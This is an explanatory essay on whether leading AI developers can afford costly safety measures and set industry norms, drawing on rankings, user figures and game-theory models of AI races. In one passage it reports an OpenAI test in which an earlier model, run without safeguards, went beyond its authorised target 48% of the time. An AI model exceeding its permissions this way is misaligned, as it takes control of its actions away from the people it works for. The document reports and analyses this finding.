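# Market leaders and norms on AI safety and values: what a lead allows, and whether leaders can be relied on

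## Who leads, what a costly measure is, and what a norm is

A frontier developer is a company that trains AI models at or near the highest capability available. In late 2026, Anthropic (which makes Claude), OpenAI (ChatGPT) and Google (Gemini) led public test rankings. They compete for many of the same customers, and precautions against the harm their models might do take time and money that a competitor can spend on something else.

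Some people who worry about that harm put their hope in whichever developer is ahead. A company with rivals close behind, they reason, cannot afford a precaution that slows it down or irritates its customers, while a company well in front can. It could use that freedom to make its models safer and better behaved, and the rest of the industry would come to do the same. The hope has five premises:

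1. Competition holds costly measures back. Developers would take more precautions if they did not fear losing ground by it.
2. A lead relieves the pressure, so the developer in front can afford what the others cannot.
3. Rivals copy the leader.
4. The leader will want to act, and will not simply use its advantage to earn more or pull further ahead.
5. The leader's choices are worth copying.

Some of the premises matter more than others. If rivals never copy the leader, the most capable model in the world is still safer than it would have been. If the leader does not want to act, the hope fails entirely. If the leader acts and the others follow, but the choice was a poor one, the outcome may be worse than having no leadership, since firms that choose independently at least do not all make the same mistake.

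### Being ahead in users, in capability and in power

A market leader is the firm ahead in sales or users. A lead is how many months one developer is ahead of the next in capability. Dominance, a term from competition law, is stronger than either. A dominant firm can set its prices and terms largely regardless of what competitors and customers do. In late 2026 no AI developer had all three, though people often speak as if one did.

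The testing firm Artificial Analysis (2026) measures capability with its Intelligence Index, which combines nine sets of test tasks and gives a quarter of the weight each to office-type knowledge work, coding, science, and general knowledge and reasoning. Anthropic's best model ranks first (Artificial Analysis, *Claude Fable 5.2 (max)*). OpenAI's ranks second, five points above the company's previous flagship, which brings it to 62 (Artificial Analysis, *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index*, 2026). Google's is one point behind OpenAI's (Artificial Analysis, *Google continues to accelerate its release cadence with Gemini 4 Neon*, 2026).

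Ranking by number of users gives a different order. The fairest comparison comes from the analytics firm Sensor Tower, which applies one method to every app. The News in Data's *ChatGPT reached a billion weekly users in under four years* includes its estimates for May. The companies' own counts are more recent but harder to compare, because OpenAI counts weekly users and Google counts monthly users of the Gemini app. In December, DoNews' *ChatGPT AI 周活用户超 12 亿，付费用户超过 1 亿* covered the press briefing where OpenAI gave its latest figure. SiliconANGLE's *Google's Gemini AI app passes 1 billion monthly active users* (2026) has Google's August figure.

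| Developer | Best public model, November 2026 | Intelligence Index | Monthly users, May 2026 (Sensor Tower) | Company's own latest count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Claude Fable 5.2 | 65 | 245 million | none published |
| OpenAI | GPT-6.2 Astra | about 62 | 1.1 billion | over 1.2 billion a week |
| Google | Gemini 4 Neon | 61 | 662 million | over 1 billion a month |

So the developer with the highest-scoring model had less than a quarter of the users of the developer in second place. Meta is an even clearer example. Being built into WhatsApp and Instagram helped its assistant reach a billion monthly users, by Meta's own count, within 20 months of launch. But when Artificial Analysis introduced the current version of its index in late October, Anthropic and OpenAI held the top five places and Google held the sixth.

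The user figures may be inaccurate. Google announced 900 million Gemini users, while Sensor Tower estimated 662 million for the same month. Radar Digital's *OpenAI questioned over number of ChatGPT users* cites a study in which OpenAI acknowledges that people with several accounts or devices can be counted more than once. Corrections of that size probably wouldn't cost OpenAI its place as market leader, but Google is a greater threat to it. Hale (2026), in *ChatGPT market share falls below 50% for first time*, reported in June that ChatGPT no longer had half the market.

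The lead in capability changes faster. On 27 October 2026 Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 led the index with 58 points, ahead of Google's best model at 50. A day later Google took first place with 59 (Artificial Analysis, *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1*, 2026), although only selected users could try its new model then. By 17 November both Anthropic and OpenAI had passed it. The order also depends on the test. In *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) ranked GPT-6.2 Astra first on 206 tasks from fields such as chip design, law and biology, though they thought it was bad at software engineering.

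The price lists are evidence against dominance. Artificial Analysis (2026) gives the June launch price of Claude Fable 5, an earlier model in Anthropic's top line, as $10 per million tokens of input and $50 per million tokens of output (a token is a word or a piece of one). Fable 5.2 costs $8 and $40. OpenAI charges the same for GPT-6.2 Astra, after cutting its own price by a fifth, and Google launched Gemini 4 Carbon at half price. Cheaper computing may explain part of this, but two rivals charging the same price are most likely watching each other, which a dominant firm would not need to do.

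### How long a lead lasts

It makes sense to measure a lead in months because a developer would use much of it to take more time. A developer that is three months ahead could test for eight more weeks and still lead, but we couldn't work that out from a gap of three index points.

Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, made such an estimate for open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download. He took each model's score on a scale that stays constant over time, found the first day a publicly available proprietary model had reached that score, and counted the days since. The Chinese model Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when its weights were released on 4 November. By 3 December it was 93 days behind, only because 29 days had passed without a better open-weight model. Amazon Ergo, the best American open-weight model, was 177 days behind. The research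 group Epoch AI, which has its own index, puts the average lag since January 2026 at four months.

The gap among the leading developers is shorter than those gaps between the frontier and its followers. Google reached its score of 59 on 28 October, and two competitors had beaten it 20 days later. Anthropic had a larger margin in June, when it released Claude Fable 5 nearly five points ahead of any other company's model. When it later released Claude Opus 5, OpenAI's best model was two points behind it, according to the scores in *Claude Debuts Another Opus*.

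These figures cover only released models. Raschka notes that companies may have reached the same scores earlier with models they kept private, so the true lead could be longer or shorter than the public one, and outsiders have no good way to find out.

### What a costly measure costs

A costly measure is a safety or value measure that makes the developer give up time, computing power, customers or revenue that a rival could keep by not adopting it. The comparison with the rival matters because a good deal of safety work earns back its cost. OpenAI advertised GPT-6 Astra at launch as the world's "most intelligent and aligned" model. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* describes a test of whether a model given a difficult or impossible task will go beyond what it has permission to do. By the company's account, GPT-6 Astra never did, while the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol, run without its production safeguards, went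 beyond the authorised target 48% of the time. OpenAI offers this as a reason to buy, saying that customers can hand over work with more confidence. A developer needs no lead to do this kind of work, because customers reward it. The hope placed in market leaders is that they will adopt measures that customers will not pay for.

Some of these measures delay a release. A developer that holds back a finished model for further tests loses sales in those weeks and may also lose its rank. If Google had held back Gemini 4 Carbon for three weeks in the autumn of 2026, the model would never have ranked first. Many developers release in stages, which is a milder form of delay. OpenAI, for example, gave GPT-6 Astra to a limited set of organisations some days before its paying subscribers. But firms also stage releases for commercial reasons, such as a shortage of chips, so a slow launch is not in itself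 evidence of caution.

Computing power is scarce throughout the AI industry, and whatever a company uses for safety research or for monitoring models is unavailable for training its next model or serving customers. In 2023 OpenAI promised to put a fifth of the computing power it had then secured into research on controlling AI systems more capable than people. A rival that made no such promise could use the same share of its own computing power for its products.

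Refused business is easier to see from outside. Anthropic's usage policy, for instance, forbids ordinary customers to design weapons with Claude, so the company turns away arms makers that would pay for that work. How much a refusal costs depends on who is asking and whether a competitor will accept the work.

The last kind of cost is a product that people like less. Claude Fable 5 runs on the same underlying model as Claude Mythos 5, with added guardrails for requests about cybersecurity, biology, chemistry and distillation (training another model on Claude's answers). When the system flags a request as possibly harmful, it can pass the request to an older and weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8. Anthropic said this happened in fewer than 5% of sessions. Artificial Analysis, which tested the model before release, saw it in about 8% of the tasks in its index, mostly on scientific questions. The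 two figures are compatible because few ordinary users ask as many hard science questions as a benchmark contains. Still, a chemist with a harmless question could pay for Fable 5 and get an answer from Opus 4.8.

Fable 5 still ranked first with those handovers included in its score, so in this case the leading developer adopted a costly measure and kept its lead, though customers complained. With Claude Opus 5, Anthropic stopped the handovers for biology, chemistry and the life sciences, saying that this model was less dangerous in those areas. That explanation may well be right, but the change also removed an annoyance for customers when OpenAI was two points behind, and the outside evidence does not distinguish between the two motives.

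### Safety measures and value measures

The handover to a weaker model is a safety measure, meant to make serious harm less likely, in this case harm that a user might do with the model's help. Other safety measures guard against the model itself acting outside its developer's control. Value measures concern AI character, the stable dispositions that determine how an AI system acts when values conflict. For example, a developer can train a model to tell a user plainly that their business plan is likely to fail, or to find something encouraging to say. No lives are at stake, but the answer matters to the user, and to society when a billion people ask for advice each week. Training for candor can also be costly for the developer if people prefer an assistant that flatters them.

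Safety and values overlap. Honesty is a value, and it is also a safeguard, because people can supervise an honest system more easily than a deceptive one. The distinction is still useful because people agree more about safety. Hardly anyone wants an AI system to help build a biological weapon, so a leader that prevents this does what its critics would want as well. People disagree deeply about when a model should obey, when it should refuse and what it should say about contested moral questions. A leader whose answers spread through the industry settles those questions for many people who never chose it, and much more then depends on whether its choices are worth copying.

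Developers publish their intentions in two kinds of text. One is the value document, which states how a developer's models should behave. Anthropic's constitution for Claude describes the character the company wants the model to have and explains why. OpenAI's Model Spec includes an order of authority that puts OpenAI's rules first, then instructions from a business that builds on the model, then instructions from the user. Developers must separately train their models to follow these documents, and that training is imperfect.

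A safety framework is a developer's published policy on which safeguards it will have in place at each level of dangerous capability. Its central promise is conditional. If tests show, for example, that a model could give real help to someone making a biological weapon, the developer will not release it until certain protections work. Anthropic calls its framework the Responsible Scaling Policy, OpenAI has a Preparedness Framework, and Google DeepMind has a Frontier Safety Framework. Unlike a value document, which governs the model's conduct, a safety framework governs the company's, so it can require a developer to wait while its rivals go ahead.

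### A norm, a law and a habit

A norm is a practice that most firms in an industry follow and expect of one another, whether or not the law requires it. Anthropic and OpenAI charge the same price for their best models, but this is a result of competition rather than a norm, because neither would accuse the other of misconduct for charging less. When a firm departs from a norm, it is expected to explain why to its peers, and often to its own staff.

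If only Anthropic passed risky questions to a weaker model, that would be one firm's habit, which it could drop at any time. If most frontier developers did the same and disapproved of any that didn't, it would be a norm. If a statute required it, with fines for firms that refused, it would be law. Publishing a safety framework has come closer to being a norm than most practices in AI. Some practices start as one firm's habit and later become law.

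A law can bind all competitors from the same day, so none of them gains an advantage by holding out. But a norm usually spreads from firm to firm, and until it has spread, early adopters are at a disadvantage to firms that hold out. Some firm has to go first, and the case for looking to the leader is that it can best withstand that disadvantage.

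## Why competition makes costly safety measures hard to keep

In a collective action problem, everyone would be better off if all held back, but each gains by not holding back. Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, who all worked at OpenAI at the time, argued in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019) that AI safety could become a problem of this kind. Suppose one company speeds up by spending less on safety. It gains on its rivals, so they cut their own safety spending to catch up. Once all of them have done this, their relative positions are about the same as before, but every system is more dangerous.

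Some collective action problems among companies benefit the public. In a price war, the companies would all earn more if none of them cut prices, and competition law exists partly to stop them from agreeing to keep prices up. When companies compete by cutting safety, however, the public loses too.

Most of the evidence for the first premise comes from economic models, because nobody can observe the same AI industry with and without competition. These models show what follows from their assumptions, but the assumptions need to be checked separately. There is also a little laboratory evidence. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), paired players took more risks when they were behind.

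### A race with one winner

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, imagined several teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability *c*, drawn at random between zero and a maximum *µ*, and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (total safety). A team's score is *c* − *s*, so precautions slow it down, and the team with the highest score builds its AI first. That AI works as intended with a probability equal to the winner's *s*, and otherwise there is a disaster.

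A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and another team's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is enmity. At an enmity of 0, a team doesn't mind who wins, and at an enmity of 1, it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) gives the example of an enmity of 0.4, where a team considers a rival's success 40% as bad as a disaster.

The simplest case has *n* teams that know nobody's capability, including their own. Suppose a team considers cutting its safety level by a small amount. Per unit of the cut, its chance of winning rises by 1/*µ*, and winning instead of letting a rival win is worth *s* × *e*. But the cut also makes its AI more dangerous in the cases where it would have won anyway, which is one time in *n*. The team therefore keeps cutting as long as *se*/*µ* is greater than 1/*n*, and stops at

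*s* = *µ*/(*en*).

The teams' choices form a Nash equilibrium, meaning that no team can do better by changing only its own choice. The chance of disaster is then 1 − *µ*/(*en*), or zero if *µ* is at least *en*.

Adding teams increases the danger, because a team that would probably have lost anyway risks little by skimping on safety. More enmity between teams also increases it. A higher *µ* reduces the danger, because differences in capability then decide the race and a team gains little by skimping. When *µ* is close to zero, the only equilibrium is for every team to take no precautions.

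Armstrong and colleagues repeated the calculation for teams that know their own capability and for teams that know everyone's. Their formulas give the following chances of disaster when *µ* is 1, meaning that the largest possible lead in capability helps a team as much as dropping every precaution would.

| Teams | Enmity | No team knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Every team knows all |
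|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 5 | 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |

The race is always safest when teams know nobody's capabilities, including their own. A team that knows it is weak takes bigger risks, because it has little hope of winning otherwise. If all capabilities are public, the strongest team always wins, but it drops precautions when the second team is close behind. Whether public or private knowledge is safer depends on the level of enmity between teams. At an enmity of 0.5, for example, public knowledge is safer.

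The rule that extra teams increase the danger also has an exception. They can reduce it if each team knows only its own capability, and capability counts for much more than risk-taking. With *µ* at 5 and enmity at 0.5, the chance of disaster is 3% for two teams and 1.3% for five. Only weak teams take risks in this case, and a weak team is less likely to finish first among five teams than between two.

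These results depend on strong assumptions: the race ends when one team wins, the losers' systems do no harm afterwards, a disaster is equally bad for every team, and the teams choose once and cannot react to one another. These assumptions fit a race towards a single decisive invention better than they fit the industry of late 2026, where Google took first place on a capability index and lost it within three weeks. Askell and colleagues wrote that AI development might be a perpetual race, and that the first firm into a market sometimes does worse than later ones, which can build on its research and learn from its experience with customers. If being first brings little advantage, a firm has little reason to cut corners for it, so they presented their own argument as an analysis of the more pessimistic scenarios. But a perpetual race still gives firms a reason to hurry, especially when the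 gaps between them are small.

### Speed and safety from one budget

*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models the same conflict as a budget choice. Each firm divides limited resources between speed and safety. Spending more on safety makes a catastrophe less likely, but it slows the firm down and so lowers its chance of being first to reach AGI (artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that performs a wide range of cognitive tasks at or above human level).

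The economists then divide the same total money and talent among more firms. Each firm puts a larger share of what it has into speed, so AGI comes sooner and is more likely to end in catastrophe. This separates the effect of more rivals from the effect of more investment, which usually occur together.

There is also a critical number of firms above which the expected value of reaching AGI, allowing for the risk, turns from positive to negative for each firm. Firms race even above that number. In a summary published by the University of Chicago's Harris School of Public Policy (2026), Dziuda explained that a catastrophe would hit a firm whether or not it was still in the market, so a firm that drops out while the others continue faces much the same danger and gives up its chance of winning. She and her colleagues think this helps to explain why some executives warn of disaster while spending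 billions on the technology.

Giving every firm more resources always brings AGI closer, but the effect on safety depends on the same critical number of competitors. With few competitors, extra resources reduce the risk of catastrophe because each firm can spend more on both speed and safety, but with many competitors they increase it. Restricting computing power could therefore make catastrophe more likely in an industry with few firms.

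The result about commitments is the most encouraging one for anyone who hopes that a market leader will improve the industry. If one firm can credibly commit to more safety and a slower pace, its rivals' best response is to slow down too, and all of them can end up better off. Rivals don't have to share the firm's values, but they do have to believe its commitment, and they have little reason to if the firm can quietly go back on it. The economists add that firms may call for industry-wide rules out of self-interest, since a rule that binds everyone reduces the pressure to sacrifice safety.

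Their model assumes that being first is enormously valuable, that a catastrophe is possible and would hurt every firm, and that whatever goes into speed is lost to safety. The last assumption is too strict for work that makes a product both safer and more useful. The value of being first also explains much of the racing in other models. In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026), for instance, most of the extra incentive to race comes from competition for the prize, and much less comes from firms' disregard for the danger they impose on one another.

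### When rivals can see each other, and when they can't

Developers watch one another's releases and respond, which the teams in *Racing to the Precipice* cannot do. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) studied two firms that can speed up, slow down or pause at any time. A safety threshold, which represents the state of safety research and the readiness of institutions, rises steadily but more slowly than the firms can advance. A disaster can happen only while the best model is above the threshold, and it would permanently end both firms' profits. The firms can race at full speed or pace themselves by advancing only as fast as the threshold rises.

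Fudenberg and Koh summarize the danger of racing in a single number, the effective hazard, and find two cutoffs for it. The cutoffs depend on three quantities: *α*, the rate at which a firm's profit grows with its own capability; *β*, the rate at which its profit shrinks with its rival's capability; and *g*, the speed of the threshold when a firm's top speed is 1. If the hazard is below (1 − *g*)(*α* − *β*), the firms race and permanent pacing cannot last. If it is above (1 − *g*)*α*, pacing is stable and all-out racing is not. Between the cutoffs, either can be stable. For example, if *α* is 2, *β* is 1 and *g* is 0.5, the cutoffs are 0.5 and 1.

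Below the lower cutoff, both firms earn more by racing together than by pacing together, because they count only the profits they would lose in a disaster, not the harm to anyone else. Ending the rivalry between two such firms would therefore not make them careful, which qualifies the first premise. Pacing is easier to sustain when safety research progresses faster or firms are more patient about profits.

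Between the cutoffs, competition causes the harm, because both firms would prefer to pace but neither can bring that about by slowing down alone. In one of Fudenberg and Koh's examples, the effective hazard is 0.9 and one firm has a small lead. If the leader paces itself until its rival catches up, while the rival races throughout, it earns 0.3396 per unit of its starting profit. If it races immediately, it earns 0.3448. Pacing itself lowers its profit by only about 1.5%, but a firm that maximizes profit will still choose to race.

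Secrecy makes this worse. Fudenberg and Koh next assume that a firm sees its rival's progress only when the rival deploys a model, some fixed time after building it. A firm could then agree to pace itself and race in private. With a delay of six months and a threshold that rises at half the firms' top speed, it would gain a hidden lead worth three months of full-speed work. The rival could never close that gap if both raced afterwards, since neither can go faster than full speed. When the danger is moderate, pacing therefore survives only if the delay is short enough. (At low danger it fails whatever the delay, and at high danger it survives whatever the delay.)

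Because frontier developers keep some models private, Fudenberg and Koh suggest letting outside evaluators, such as METR, a group that tests AI systems for dangerous capabilities, work inside each company and report on its progress. Rivals would then learn of a breach sooner, without anyone having to release a model earlier.

AI executives have described a similar problem. At Davos in January 2026, an interviewer asked Google DeepMind's chief executive, Demis Hassabis, whether he would favour a pause if he knew that every competitor would pause too. He said, "I think so." Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, agreed but said an enforceable agreement was very hard to get. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) quotes this exchange and examines what such an agreement would need. In the paper's model, stopping is final. If firms learn of each other's stops too slowly, they may both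 race until disaster. Each firm also needs some confidence that its rival is the kind that would ever stop. If that confidence is low, the firms always race to disaster, and if it is middling, they may either stop at once or never stop.

Faster detection does not always help. A firm that will soon learn whether its rival has stopped can wait for the rival to go first, and if both firms wait, neither goes first. At moderate levels of trust, better monitoring can therefore keep both firms from stopping early when they otherwise would have, and early stopping returns only when detection becomes faster still.

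Armstrong and colleagues find that information increases the danger, while Fudenberg and Koh mostly find that it makes restraint possible. The results are compatible because they concern different kinds of information. Armstrong's teams learn how strong their rivals are but cannot respond to what they do, whereas Fudenberg and Koh's firms learn whether a rival has broken its word and can retaliate. The second situation seems closer to an industry that releases new AI models every few weeks, though a two-firm model makes agreement look easier than it would be among the actual developers.

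### Safety that customers pay for

These models largely leave out customers who would pay more for a safer product, though many markets have such customers. Few people would pay much for a car without working brakes, as OpenAI pointed out in *Why responsible AI development needs cooperation on safety* (2019), its summary of the argument by Askell and colleagues. A firm that sells dangerous products can lose customers and its reputation, and can face lawsuits and stricter regulation. If the firm and its customers knew exactly how dangerous a product was, and it could hurt nobody else, competition would push the firm towards making it safer.

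Drug makers gain a great deal by reaching the market first, yet they do not generally race to the bottom on safety. Askell and colleagues think the most plausible reason is that established industries have made companies bear more of the cost of their failures, through regulation, self-regulation, liability and buyers' choices. Together these set a minimum level of safety that the public finds acceptable, and companies compete above it. A drug maker that skipped its trials would not reach the market sooner, because the regulator would refuse to approve the drug. According to OpenAI's summary, airlines even profit from strict oversight, because passengers trust an industry whose accidents governments always investigate.

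The drug industry is only partly a counterexample to the first premise. It shows that fierce competition can coexist with costly precautions. But drug makers take many of those precautions under rules that also bind their competitors, so they don't have to rely on others to follow their example.

All these incentives are weaker in AI. Most customers cannot judge how dangerous a complex model is, just as passengers cannot inspect aviation software. Even developers find it hard to predict failures, and regulators find it harder. When Askell and colleagues wrote, hardly any laws dealt with AI specifically. There are more now, but the danger is still hard to measure.

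Whether customers will pay for a safety measure depends on who would be hurt without it. If a coding agent deletes a company's files, leaks its confidential data or goes beyond its instructions, the company notices and can move to a competitor. Competition probably helps prevent these failures, and OpenAI used GPT-6 Astra's record of staying within its instructions to sell it.

Other harms fall on people who didn't buy the product. A car with faulty brakes may hit pedestrians as well as injure the people inside. If a court buys software that makes biased predictions about defendants, the defendants suffer. Some damage from AI, such as a gradual loss of trust in what people read online, has no obvious victim who could sue, and some may fall on people who are not yet born. Customers may also do harm themselves by misusing AI, and a government that wants to spy on its critics will not pay extra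 for a system that prevents spying. Microsoft warned in 2018 that its customers could use facial recognition to invade privacy or suppress political speech, and asked for regulation that would make companies invest in safeguards.

Claude Fable 5's handovers to a weaker model are the same kind of measure. The customer gets worse answers, and the benefit goes to strangers who might otherwise be victims of an attack. Those strangers will never know they benefited and have no way to pay Anthropic for it.

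Liability can make a developer pay for harm to outsiders, but only up to what the developer and its insurers can afford. The developer therefore gives much less weight than it should to a catastrophe that would cost many times that amount. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) says companies have less reason to invest in safety when harms are spread out, delayed or hard to trace.

The first premise is therefore true of some safety measures and false of others. Competition encourages precautions against harms that customers notice soon and can trace to the product, but discourages precautions against harms that are rare, delayed or borne by others. Such harms include many of the dangers people fear most from advanced AI. Askell and colleagues also warn against assuming that companies care only about profit. They make this assumption to study a bad case, but they think it is false,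 because employees of AI companies care how their products affect people. They fear that the assumption could become self-fulfilling.

### Is the race a prisoner's dilemma?

A prisoner's dilemma is a game in which each player does better by defecting whatever the other does, although both would prefer that neither defected. Abraham, Kavner and Moon, of the research organization RAND, model the AI race this way in *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*. If they are right, a promise of restraint is worthless without enforcement. In the 2026 essay *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, a writer who teaches philosophy argues instead that a large enough risk of catastrophe turns the race into a stag hunt, a game in which each player prefers to cooperate as long as the other does.

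In the essay, two sides decide whether to build a superintelligent AI. A side gains *W* if it wins and loses *W* if the other side wins. The winner loses control of its AI with probability *q*, in which case both sides lose *D*. If both build, each has an even chance of winning. If neither builds, both get zero. The table shows one side's expected payoff when *W* is 1 and *D* is 9.

| What the two sides do | Expected result if *q* is 5% | Expected result if *q* is 20% |
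|---|---|---|
| Both pause | 0 | 0 |
| It builds and its rival pauses | +0.5 | −1.0 |
| Both build | −0.45 | −1.8 |
| It pauses and its rival builds | −1.4 | −2.6 |

When the risk of catastrophe is 5%, each side does better by building whatever its rival does, so the game is a prisoner's dilemma. At 20%, a side still does better by building if its rival builds, but it does better by pausing if its rival pauses. Pausing becomes the better response to a rival's pause once the risk, *q*, exceeds *W*/(*W* + *D*), where *W* is the value of winning and *D* is the harm from catastrophe. That threshold is 10% if catastrophe is 9 times as bad as winning is good, and 1% if it is 99 times as bad.

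The reasoning is correct, and Fudenberg and Koh's more elaborate models have a similar structure, in which racing is the only stable outcome at low risk but either racing or restraint can be stable at higher risk. But a stag hunt can still end with both sides racing. Under the essay's payoffs, when the risk is 20%, a side should pause only if it thinks its rival is at least 44% likely to pause. When the risk is 11%, just above the level at which the game becomes a stag hunt, it has to be 90% sure. The essay acknowledges that verification and assurance are the hard part.

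The ratio of 9 to 1 is also open to dispute. In the comments on *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, a reader pointed out that building superintelligence quickly could let an individual live more or less forever instead of dying of old age. Someone who values winning as highly as they fear catastrophe faces a prisoner's dilemma until the risk reaches 50%. According to the essay, Amodei and Elon Musk have put the risk at 10% or more, which at a ratio of 9 to 1 could leave them at the point where the race stops being a prisoner's dilemma. But the essay assumes that only the winner's AI can cause a catastrophe. If a loser's AI could cause one too, restraint would look better, and at high enough risk a side should pause even when its rival does not.

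Askell and colleagues had already listed what makes cooperation easier, and their conditions amount to changes in payoffs like these. Companies cooperate more readily if they trust one another, gain a lot when all of them cooperate and lose a lot when none do. It also helps if a company loses little by cooperating alone and gains little by cheating. OpenAI gives the example of lead-free solder. Electronics makers had to switch to it for products sold in the European Union, so a maker that complied had little to fear from one that didn't.

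The essay is most convincing about the choice it describes, whether to build superintelligence at all. Costly safety measures usually involve much smaller choices. A developer that skips three weeks of testing keeps revenue it can count on, and adds what it probably considers a tiny risk, mostly to other people. The prisoner's dilemma usually describes such choices better than the stag hunt does, even if the same developer would gladly join a general pause. A leader that wants others to follow can go first in a stag hunt to reassure rivals that restraint is safe, but in a prisoner's dilemma those rivals do best to take the customers it has turned away.

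## How much room a lead gives the firm that holds it

The second premise, that a lead relieves competitive pressure, is clearly true when the lead is overwhelming. A firm that would still win after an extra year of testing loses little by doing it. But real leads last weeks or months, and whether leads that short help depends on how fast the pressure falls as a lead grows.

### When one firm is far ahead

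*Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager, 2023) models firms that buy computing power and divide it between performance and safety. A firm's chance of winning is its share of the total performance. Spending on safety makes a disaster less likely, and a disaster harms every firm. Higher performance can also make a system harder to keep safe, and the parameter *θ* measures how much harder.

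In one version of the model, one firm can buy computing power more cheaply than its rival. As that firm's price approaches zero, the chance of avoiding a disaster approaches 100%, because the firm gets so far ahead that its rival practically cannot compete, and the leading firm can put its cheap computing power into safety.

Under the rule for winning, a firm that doubles its performance raises its chance of winning from 50% to 67% if it started level with its rival, but only from 99% to 99.5% if it already had 99 times its rival's performance. So a firm with that large a lead gives up almost no chance of winning if it spends on safety instead.

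Unless *θ* is low, smaller advantages can increase the risk of disaster. The risk at first rises as one firm's price for computing power falls, and it drops only once the firm's advantage is large. This is because cheaper computing power initially improves performance faster than it pays for the extra safety that better performance requires.

A subsidy's effect on the rival also matters. When *θ* is low, both firms willingly invest in safety, and subsidizing the stronger firm widens the gap and pushes the weaker one to cut corners. When *θ* is fairly high, which Jensen and colleagues think more likely, a moderate subsidy does more good if it goes to the stronger firm, because a wider gap relieves some of the pressure on that firm. When *θ* is very high, subsidizing neither firm is safest.

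In this model, having the most safety-minded firm in front is reliably safer only if the firms differ a lot. If only the winner can cause a disaster and one firm thinks safety is trivially easy, it is better to help the other firm. But if the firms differ only in how bad they think a disaster would be, it is often safer to help the bolder one. It reacts more strongly to competition, so it cuts corners when it is behind and spends more on safety when it is ahead, while the careful firm gives up less safety in either position.

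Jensen and colleagues could not solve their equations exactly, so they computed the outcome for many combinations of values and describe their claims as robust observations rather than mathematical results. Their claim about an overwhelming advantage also depends on the prize being fixed. A firm that earns more from a more capable model has a reason to hurry even without competitors. In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh find that a monopolist keeps developing until the extra profit no longer justifies the extra danger, and that two competing firms never stop earlier than a monopolist would.

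Cheap computing power also helps a firm more than a lead does, because it both helps the firm to win and makes safety cheaper. A developer that is ahead in capability but pays the same prices as its rivals gets only the help with winning.

### What a firm wants in return for a month's delay

In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, the economist Li Gan quantifies the pressure using a model of three firms that develop AI through a takeoff period. The period starts when AI can automate machine learning engineering and ends when it surpasses human scientists in every field. Each firm decides how much of its computing power to put into capability research. A firm that does this research more slowly has more time to learn about safety before each new level of capability, but finishes later. A catastrophe at any firm destroys the value of all three.

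Gan adds up the danger over time as a cumulative hazard. A hazard of 1% a month for a year adds up to 0.12, which means a catastrophe probability of about 11%. A firm's hurdle is the cut in cumulative hazard that it requires before it will accept one more month of delay. The cut is measured as if all the firms slowed down together. With *N* firms the hurdle is

*r* + (*N* − 1)*r* + *κ*(*N* − 1)*π*,

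where *r* is the monthly discount rate, *κ* is the contest sensitivity (how much the prize for commercial leadership depends on finishing early), and *π* is the prize's share of the industry's total value. In Gan's main scenario *N* is 3, *r* is 0.25%, *κ* is 0.075 and *π* is one half.

| Part of the hurdle | Why it makes a firm hurry | Size per month |
|---|---|---|
| Discounting, *r* | Later income is worth less | 0.25% |
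| Hazard externality, (*N* − 1)*r* | A firm that slows down alone reduces only its own third of the danger | 0.5% |
| Contest, *κ*(*N* − 1)*π* | A later finish gives rivals a better chance of the prize | 7.5% |

The total is about 8.3% a month. A rule binding all three firms would have a hurdle of only 0.25%, because a shared delay doesn't change any firm's chance of winning the prize.

Racing firms put half their computing power into capability research, finish in 18 months and run a 75% risk of catastrophe. Under the best common rule, they would take 69 months and the risk would be 6%, but capability research would get only 0.06% of their computing power. If the rule could delay the finish by at most a year, the risk would still be 47%.

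A lead can reduce only the contest part of the hurdle. It does not make a firm more patient or give it control over the danger its rivals create. The contest part is by far the largest in this scenario, which supports the second premise. If the prize did not depend on speed, the firms would voluntarily cut research to 0.33%, and the risk would fall to 12%.

The number of serious rivals also matters. Going from two firms to four raises the hurdle from 5.0% to 10.6% and the risk from 53% to 81%. A leader whose advantage drove one of its two rivals out of the race would therefore gain a good deal of room.

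In Gan's model, the pressure would also disappear without a leader if every firm published its capability findings at once. None could get ahead, so all of them would slow to the pace of the common rule. Actual open-source releases fall well short of this because they come late and firms keep some research private. The contest therefore stops mattering in the model if nobody can catch the leader or if nobody can lead, and neither was true of the industry in late 2026.

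### The price of a three-month delay

The contest formula makes it possible to work out how much a lead is worth. If a firm will finish *L* months before two rivals that are level with each other, its chance of winning the prize is

*p* = e^(*κL*) / (e^(*κL*) + 2).

With *κ* at 0.075, each month of head start multiplies a firm's odds against a rival by about 1.08, and a year multiplies them by 2.5. Gan uses the formula to calculate that a firm with a one-year lead has a 55% chance of winning the prize.

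The same formula gives the cost of waiting. Suppose a firm spends three months on extra tests while its rivals carry on as before. The table shows what it loses. The last column compares the loss with the firm's whole stake, which is a base value that it keeps whoever wins, plus its chance of a prize worth three times as much. (The losses come from unrounded figures.)

| Lead before the delay | Chance of the prize before | Chance after | Points lost | Share of the stake lost |
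|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 33.3% | 28.5% | 4.8 | 7.2% |
| 3 months | 38.5% | 33.3% | 5.2 | 7.2% |
| 12 months | 55.2% | 49.5% | 5.6 | 6.3% |
| 24 months | 75.2% | 70.7% | 4.4 | 4.1% |
| 36 months | 88.2% | 85.6% | 2.6 | 2.1% |

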